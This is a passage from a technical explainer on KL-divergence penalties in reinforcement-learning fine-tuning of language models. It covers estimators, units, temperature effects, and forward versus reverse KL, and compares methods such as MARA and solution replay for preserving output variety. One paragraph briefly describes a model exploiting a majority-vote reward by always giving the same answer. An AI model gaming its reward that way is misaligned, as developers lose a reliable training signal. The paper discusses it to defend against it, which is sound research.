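- **$K_3$ in the loss**, the usual choice with GRPO, was stable, but it penalises the forward KL at each token, on text that the aligned model wrote.

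This last quantity is neither the forward nor the reverse KL between whole sequences. In the earlier example of a reference with 100 equally likely plots, one token could pick one of ten characters and a second could pick one of ten events. If the aligned model gives one combination a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly among the other 99, reverse KL is 4.59 nats and forward KL is 6.78. Summing the forward KL at each token along the aligned model's own stories gives 14.0 on average, because nearly all of those stories reach the second token through the favoured character, after which the other nine events have almost no probability.

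Shah and colleagues found that $K_1$ in the reward gave more accurate models than $K_3$ in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training data. The runs with $K_3$ in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL. The runs with $K_1$ in the reward ended with lower entropy, so the more accurate set-up also had more concentrated choices, though Shah and colleagues did not count distinct solutions. Two runs described as using "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" can thus have had different penalties or, with $K_1$ in the loss, none.

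### Units, targets and published values

A KL of 5 nats (7.2 bits) over a 500-token story averages 0.01 nats (0.0144 bits) per token. A model with a reported KL of 0.01 has therefore kept nearly all its plots if that figure is a total, but could have lost nearly all of them if it is an average over several hundred tokens.

A small figure can also be a setting. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, from 2019, chose a target KL and let a controller adjust the penalty to reach it:

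$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

The clip function keeps the error $e_t$ between −0.2 and 0.2. If the KL is twice the target, the unclipped error is 1, the function reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 updates to double. If the KL is too low, β falls and the model can move further away. The controller brings runs with different random seeds to about the same KL, which makes them comparable. But the final KL then reflects the developer's choice of target, so it isn't evidence that training changed the model only slightly.

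It also matters whether the KL target is a total per response or an average per token. If responses become ten times longer, a fixed total allows a tenth as much KL per token on average, while a fixed per-token average allows ten times as much KL per response.

Later practice returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. Lambert adds that practitioners watch the KL during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The check is reasonable for that purpose, but it would not detect a model that always writes the same plot.

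Papers on KL penalties often plot the divergence as a curve but omit the final value and average response length needed to convert between total and per-token KL. For instance, Lambert shows a run that trained OLMo-2-7B directly from the base model with β = 0. Reward climbed over about a million responses, while the KL rose and then fluctuated. In the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, each answer is a single choice, so the medians of 0.012 to 0.045 nats are both the total and the rate per decision. The same rate at every token of a 500-token story would total 6 to 22.5 nats.

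The coefficient β gives an upper limit on the KL where a paper reports no value. Before training, the KL is zero, so the penalised objective equals the reference model's average reward. If a trained model scores at least as well on this objective, its penalty (β times the sequence KL) can't exceed its gain in average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that gain is at most 1, so the sequence KL is at most 1/β. The next table applies this limit to the settings that Shah and colleagues used.

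| Training task | β | Maximum response length (tokens) | Highest possible KL per response (nats) | Per token at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1,024 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| Mathematics | 0.1 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.010 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 1,024 | 20 | 0.020 |
| Countdown | 0.005 | 4,096 | 200 | 0.049 |

For the β of 0.001 that Tang and Munos used, the limit is 1,000 nats. Actual values may be far lower than these limits, which hold only if the code penalises the sequence-level reverse KL correctly and training has improved the objective. Even then, only the two strongest penalties in the table would rule out a complete collapse from 100 equally likely plots to one, which requires 4.61 nats.

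### Sampling temperature

According to the formula in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each next-token probability $p_i$ with

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power $1/T$. Developers commonly compute KL at temperature 1, but users and researchers often sample at a lower temperature. In the studies described earlier, Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 and Zhou and Li used 0.7.

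Suppose the choice of one token selects among ten options that are equally likely under the reference model, and training raises the probability of one option to 0.3. The other nine fall to 0.078 each. At temperature 1, the KL is only 0.15 nats, and the aligned model still has 8.6 effective options. Lowering the temperature leaves the reference model's distribution uniform but amplifies the aligned model's preference.

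| Temperature | Favoured option, reference model | Favoured option, aligned model | Effective options, aligned model | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 8.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 5.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 1.80 |

At temperature 0.3 the KL is nearly 12 times as large as at temperature 1. When the reference model's options are equally likely and the shift is small, the KL is roughly proportional to $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature also raises the KL when the change is spread over many words. In the earlier story that becomes sombre word by word, the aligned model would choose the sombre word 71% of the time at temperature 0.3, up from 56.7% at temperature 1, and the KL over 500 words would rise from 4.5 nats to about 46.

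A program can easily mix the two temperatures by accident. If it samples responses at 0.3 but scores them with the probabilities at temperature 1, the average log-ratio in the ten-option example is 0.98 nats, which is not the KL at either temperature.

Sampling at a low temperature can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose that one token determines the plot in the earlier reference model, which has a favourite plot and 1,000 rarer ones. At temperature 0.6, this model produces the favourite 99% of the time, and its effective number of plots falls from 63 to 1.1. An aligned model that produces the favourite 90% of the time at temperature 1 would look almost the same as the reference model if both were sampled at 0.6, although the two differ greatly at temperature 1.

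No published experiment seems to have measured the KL between an aligned model and its reference at several temperatures and also counted the distinct plots. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) computes per-token KL for creative writing between one model's distributions before and after temperature is applied, which shows how strongly temperature sharpens that model. The comparison needed here would apply the same temperature to the aligned model and its reference.

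d'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising the temperature could expose more kinds of correct solution, while sometimes lowering accuracy. Skobelev and colleagues prove that temperature changes diversity only within limits. When it is applied to whole responses, the effective number of responses can fall no lower than the number tied for most likely and rise no higher than the number with a probability above zero. Temperature applied this way also never changes the order of the responses, so if training has made a once-rare plot the most likely, no temperature returns it to its old rank.

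Making a model's text as varied as its training data also doesn't restore the same content, because some of the variety can come from poor text. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to reach the entropy of its training data. At that setting, its text fell outside the range of real continuations more often than the training data did, and was scored as less plausible by a separate language model.

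### What to report with a KL figure

A reader can interpret a KL divergence if the report states:

- **The reference model**, by checkpoint, with any resets during training. Ideally there is a second figure against the base model.
- **The direction and the text**, including which model wrote the responses and on what prompts.
- **The total per response and the average length**, from which anyone can work out the pooled average per token, and whether the unit is nats or bits.
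- **The estimator and the number of samples**, or a statement that the program summed over the whole vocabulary.
- **The temperature** for sampling and for scoring, and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. Such a rule can make forward KL infinite.
- **The penalty**, if there was one: β, its place in the reward or the loss, and any target KL.

For example, suppose a report estimates reverse KL with $K_1$ from 16 responses to each of 200 story prompts, with an average length of 510 tokens and a temperature of 1 throughout. The reverse KL might be 5.1 nats per response from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and 9.8 from the base model, which average 0.010 and 0.019 nats per token. If the report also gave the semantic entropy of the same responses, readers could see whether the plots had narrowed.

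## Does a stronger or differently placed KL penalty preserve variety?

A stronger KL penalty preserves variety when the reference model is already varied and solves the problem fairly often. Otherwise it mostly lowers accuracy. Training on a stored set of different correct solutions works better on several tasks, but it requires a program that can distinguish between solutions. The evidence comes from puzzles, database queries, code and open-ended questions, and none of the experiments counted story plots.

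### Varying the strength

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with penalties from β = 0.001 to β = 0.3. The reference was the starting model. They measured accuracy as the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Their measure of variety was the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions, which is 1 minus the collision probability among correct answers.

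Two tasks gave opposite results at β = 0.3. In the planning task, the model picks ingredients for a snack that must meet nutritional targets. In the algebra task, two answers count as different if they reach the result by different steps. The rows without a penalty come from separate comparisons in the same study.

| Task | Training | At least one success in eight | Variety among correct answers |
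|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | No penalty | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Planning | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| Planning | Replay of stored solutions | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| Algebra | No penalty | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Algebra | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Algebra | Replay of stored solutions | 0.816 | 0.039 |

On planning, the penalty kept all the variety of the starting model, which scored 0.91. A score of 0.931 corresponds to about 14 equally common solutions per problem, and 0.557 to about two. On algebra, the penalised model was less accurate than the unpenalised one and gained little variety.

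The planning task suits a KL penalty unusually well. Each answer is only six binary digits, one for each ingredient, so all the KL divergence comes from changes in which solution the model chooses. The penalty therefore acts directly on the distribution we want to preserve. In a 500-token story, the same penalty would also apply to every change in style.

The formula for the optimal model may explain why algebra went badly. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal model multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is only 28 at β = 0.3. The table shows the highest success rate per attempt that the penalty allows.

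| Success rate of the reference model | β = 0.3 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 22% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 13% | 96% |

At a success rate of 2.7%, eight attempts contain at least one correct answer about 20% of the time, close to the algebra result. This explanation requires that the small model almost never solved most of these problems before training, which is plausible because a version with 14 times as many parameters solved only 23% of them in eight attempts.

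Averaged over the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the starting variety, a larger KL penalty (β) preserved more variety but lowered accuracy. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict the gain in variety. Under that formula, equally rewarded solutions keep their original proportions at any β, so a β of 0.001 should protect them as well as 0.3.

As described earlier, training reinforces whichever solution it happens to sample most. A stronger penalty counteracts this drift sooner, which is probably one reason strength matters in practice.

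The other reason is that training may be unable to remove the errors within each strategy for solving a problem. Suppose that five strategies are equally common under the reference model and succeed 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40% of the time. At β = 0.01, a model that could learn to avoid every failure would use the strategies in proportion to their success rates, as in the earlier example of algebra and trial and error, and the best one would get a share of 24%. If the model can only choose between strategies and can't make any of them more reliable, each difference of five percentage points in success rate multiplies the odds by $e^5$, and the best strategy gets 99.3%. At β = 0.3 it would get 27%.

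Values of β are hard to compare between studies, even when both penalise the same KL divergence. Ordinary GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses, but Dr.GRPO, the variant in this sweep, does not. With rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the same β is at most about half as strong under ordinary GRPO. In Li and colleagues' database-query runs, reverse-KL penalties above 0.02 kept accuracy from rising above that of DAPO, which has no penalty.

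A KL penalty also can't help much if the reference model has already lost its variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven commercial and open models from 2026 on problems with up to 355 known solutions, and every model averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 128 of the harder graph-colouring problems on all eight attempts, but its eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

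### Reverse and forward KL as penalties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that forward KL does not reliably protect variety once a reward is added. People expect it to because it rises without limit as the trained model stops producing what the reference often produces. But the rule that reverse KL seeks a single peak and forward KL covers all of them applies to models that can represent only simple shapes, such as a single bell curve. A flexible model can match a target with many peaks under either direction, so variety depends on the target, which is set by the reward, the reference and β together.

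With a forward-KL penalty, they show, the optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards again keep their original proportions. Where rewards differ, the penalty can concentrate the model more than reverse KL does. The next table applies both formulas to the earlier example, in which a reference model tells 100 plots equally often, one plot earns a higher reward than the rest, and β is 0.1.

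| Reward advantage | Share of favoured plot, reverse KL | Effective plots, reverse KL | Share of favoured plot, forward KL | Effective plots, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 99 | 0.10 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 0.069 | 93 | 0.51 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Forward KL keeps the rare plots from almost disappearing. At an advantage of 1, the other 99 plots together still have a tenth of the probability, compared with 0.4% under reverse KL. But halving the share of every other plot adds only 0.65 nats of forward KL, compared with 1.64 nats of reverse KL, so under forward KL a modest advantage is enough to give one plot half of all stories. The same β isn't equally strong in the two directions, and a larger β for forward KL would change the comparison.

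GX-Chen and colleagues also show that β sets the balance between reward and probability under the reference. If one response has a reward of 0.75 and another, rarer under the reference, has a reward of 1, the optimum makes them equally likely at exactly one β, which is 0.132 in their example. With a larger β the common response is more likely, and with a smaller β the better-rewarded one is. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that is equally common under the reference.

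Their title overstates the mathematical result for equal rewards. They call a target varied only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. By that standard, a model that keeps a reference's uneven proportions has collapsed, even if it has lost none of the reference's variety.

Their first experiment also has a result that the optimum doesn't predict. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number that is either 1 or 2 and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Under the ordinary penalty, with β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds, all runs but one converged on a single answer. Most settled on 1, the starting model's preference, which implies that a few settled on 2. The optimum keeps the starting proportions, so it can't turn a preference for 1 into always answering 2. Those runs must have drifted to 2 during training, as in the theorem of Dang and colleagues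 for training without a penalty.

Li and colleagues viewed forward KL more favourably. They built a model that could write database queries in five styles, trained it further, then sampled 32 answers to each question and identified each answer's style from its first words. Most answers used a single style after GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, whereas the model kept several styles after training with their forward-KL term. They attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, which they say forces a model towards one high-probability solution.

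The two papers conflict on the cause, but their results are compatible. Li and colleagues applied their forward-KL term only to problems that the starting model had mastered, and they removed the reward on those problems. With no reward to trade against, the model does best by reproducing the reference's correct answers, with their mix of styles. GX-Chen and colleagues note that minimising forward KL towards a fixed target amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from that target. They contrast this with adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward, where the combined gradient isn't that of a forward KL towards any fixed target. So Li and colleagues tested a form of rehearsal, not the penalised objective whose optimum GX-Chen and colleagues derived.

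Reverse KL may also not be the cause of the collapse to one style. Dropping four of five equally common styles adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, of KL, which is a penalty of 0.016 at the paper's coefficient of 0.01. A style that succeeds two percentage points more often than the average of the five would more than offset that. The penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse, and a forward-KL penalty of the same size on the same prompts might have been too weak as well.

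The study's runs with intermediate divergences are a fairer test of KL direction. They use a parameter α that ranges from 0 for reverse KL to 1 for forward KL. As α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on databases like those in training, and from 80.1% to 83.6% on other databases. Forward KL itself scored one to two points higher on both. Direction therefore seems to make some difference to what a model can still solve, mainly on databases unlike those in training, but the study counted styles only in the five-style experiment.

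### Penalties on some prompts or some tokens

The rehearsal results suggest that the choice of which problems receive the divergence term matters at least as much as the direction of the divergence. Li and colleagues varied how many of the 8,958 training problems received a term based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the term on only the 692 problems that the starting model solved in all eight attempts, the trained model solved 73.5% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 69.0% for DAPO. With the term on every problem, this share rose to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model's 75.0%, but accuracy under greedy decoding fell to 57.4%, compared with 60.0% for DAPO. Many of those additional problems were ones the starting model rarely solved, and Li and colleagues object that storing an answer that succeeded once in eight attempts teaches the model unrepresentative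 solutions.

A KL penalty can also vary by token position. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without answer labels, in which a response is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. A model could exploit this by giving the same answer to every problem. The method applies the reward signal and the KL penalty only to the reasoning tokens, not to the final answer. The paper offers a proof that the penalty discourages the reasoning from collapsing, because the penalty for collapse grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

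The proof assumes that collapse makes the model deviate from its reference at a constant fraction of positions. This excludes the way to lose variety with the least KL divergence, which is to commit to one approach at a single early token. As shown earlier, that adds 4.6 nats when there are 100 equally likely approaches, however long the reasoning is. The theorem may still apply to a model that writes the same degenerate text everywhere, but it doesn't prevent a model from always choosing the same sensible method.

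The opposite placement, a heavier penalty on branching tokens, has a clearer theoretical case. Suppose the reference model again generates 100 plots equally often, and one plot earns 0.5 more reward. One story in 100 is well written, whatever its plot, and good writing earns another 0.5. The first token determines the plot, and the remaining tokens determine the quality of the prose.

| Penalty on the plot token | Penalty on later tokens | Share of the favoured plot | Share of well-written stories |
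|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.7% | 60% |

A uniform penalty applies equally to plot and prose. The version in the last row keeps nearly all the plots and still improves the writing. The mathematics is simple because the reward splits into two parts and the token that selects the plot is known. Neither is true of real stories. The search for forking tokens by Bigelow and colleagues took far too much computation to repeat throughout a training run. And if a story becomes sombre through hundreds of small word choices, there is no single token to protect.

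Researchers have so far applied per-token selection more often to the reward signal than to the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work that improved reasoning by updating only the minority of tokens where the model is most uncertain, and work that limits updates on tokens where probability and reward vary together. These methods might protect branching tokens as a side effect, but models are also often uncertain about the next word when the choice affects only phrasing.

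### Changing the reward

If the trouble lies in the target, one can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of good responses that the reference finds unlikely:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $z$ is the response with the highest reference probability among those whose reward exceeds a threshold. Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. If we substitute $\bar r$ into the formula for the optimum under reverse KL, the reference probability of $y$ cancels, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely. When the task was to choose 1 or 2, many MARA runs gave the two answers about equally often while still using the right format.

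This method has a weakness with longer text. It makes good texts equally likely, so a plot with more possible wordings gets more of the probability. Two stories with the same plot can differ by tens of nats in reference log-probability because one uses unusual words. The extra reward therefore goes largely to rare wording, but a story writer would want it to go to rare plots.

The test on open-ended questions fits this concern. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a simpler method that compares each response with the others in its group. They measured variety by EAD, embedding distance, and the average number of functionally distinct answers.

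| Model | Variety of wording (EAD) | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 | 1.60 |

MARA raised variety of wording the most, but its embedding diversity stayed below that of the starting model. The count of distinct answers was 0.74 higher with forward KL than with RLOO, but each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so the evidence is modest. The reverse-KL version's count is within error of the starting model's. Judged by EAD alone, training would seem to have increased variety everywhere.

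A drug-design test shows a similar gap between the number of outputs and their range. In one task, with the more lenient threshold for a good molecule, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But MARA found only 59 broadly different chemical structures, compared with 67 for the standard method, though the error ranges overlapped.

Another way to flatten the target is to add an entropy bonus with coefficient η. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for both terms together:

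$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}.$$

Among responses with equal rewards, this has the same effect as raising the temperature of the reference model's distribution over whole responses. With β = η, a response that was 10,000 times as likely as another becomes only 100 times as likely. Like MARA, the bonus acts on whole texts, so most of the added entropy in a long story would be variation in wording.

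*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes to act on outcomes instead. It divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of that outcome and subtracts the usual penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_\pi}\left[\frac{r(o)}{p_\pi(o)}\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the training code treats the scaled reward as a fixed number at each update, the division cancels the extra reinforcement that frequent outcomes receive. Without the KL penalty, updates balance when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Three plots with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would then have shares of 43%, 43% and 14%. The KL penalty moves these shares towards the reference model's, and it no longer has to prevent collapse on its own.

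The method requires the probability of each outcome, which is easy to obtain for a small set of outcomes but hard for a plot that thousands of texts could express. The scaling also makes training noisy, because a plot with a probability of 0.001 has its reward multiplied by 1,000 the few times it appears.

Simpler methods compare the responses in each training batch and need no such probability. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested two on their five tasks. GAPO weights correct answers by how often the same solution occurs in the group, and SetPO rewards an answer for how much it adds to the group's semantic variety. Relative to training without either, GAPO raised variety by 0.225 on average and SetPO by 0.066. GAPO's largest gain was 0.653, on planning, where it still preserved less variety than the strong KL penalty. The researchers used the published settings, so either method might do better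 if tuned for these tasks.

### Replaying solutions that training has already found

All these changes to the reward act on what the model currently samples. If it has stopped producing a solution, no reward can reach that solution. Replay gets around this by storing correct answers and training on them again. In the method of d'Aliberti and colleagues, the first correct answer to reach a new solution goes into a store for that problem, which can hold up to 16. Training then adds the loss

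$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\ln \pi(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the store, $e_c$ the example of solution $c$, and $|e_c|$ its length in tokens. Each solution has the same weight, however often the model found it. Apart from the division by length and a constant, this is the forward KL from an even mixture of the stored answers to the model. It resembles the rehearsal of Li and colleagues, except that the target is a balanced set of solutions instead of whatever mix the starting model had.

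The gains were large on some tasks and absent on others. The next table shows the variety among correct answers for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The middle column is a version of RLEP that fills its store of answers during training. RLEP is an earlier replay method that draws stored answers in proportion to how often the model produced them.

| Task | No replay | Replay by frequency (RLEP) | One example per solution |
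|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 0.003 | 0.344 | 0.711 |
| Countdown | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.538 |
| Python exercises | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.111 |
| Algebra | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Planning | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.484 |

The two replay methods differ in more than their weighting. A cleaner experiment changed only the weights in the new method. Weighting solutions equally instead of by frequency gave 0.318 more distinct correct solutions per problem in eight attempts, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Balancing the solutions therefore helps preserve variety by itself, as expected if variety is lost because frequent solutions reinforce themselves.

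Across three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, adding replay to Dr.GRPO raised both average accuracy and average variety. Like a KL penalty, replay cannot supply solutions that have not already been found. On algebra, it made the small model far more accurate but left its answers nearly identical to one another. In a larger test with Qwen2.5-7B, which used one training run per task, replay made little difference on planning, where the starting model was already successful.

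The method would have two further problems with stories. The loss divides by length, so the token that settles the plot of a stored 500-token story gets only 1/500 of that example's weight. This barely affects the planning answers, which have only six digits each. A replay method for stories could weight the early tokens more heavily and store one example per plot, but it would need a judge to decide which stories share a plot.
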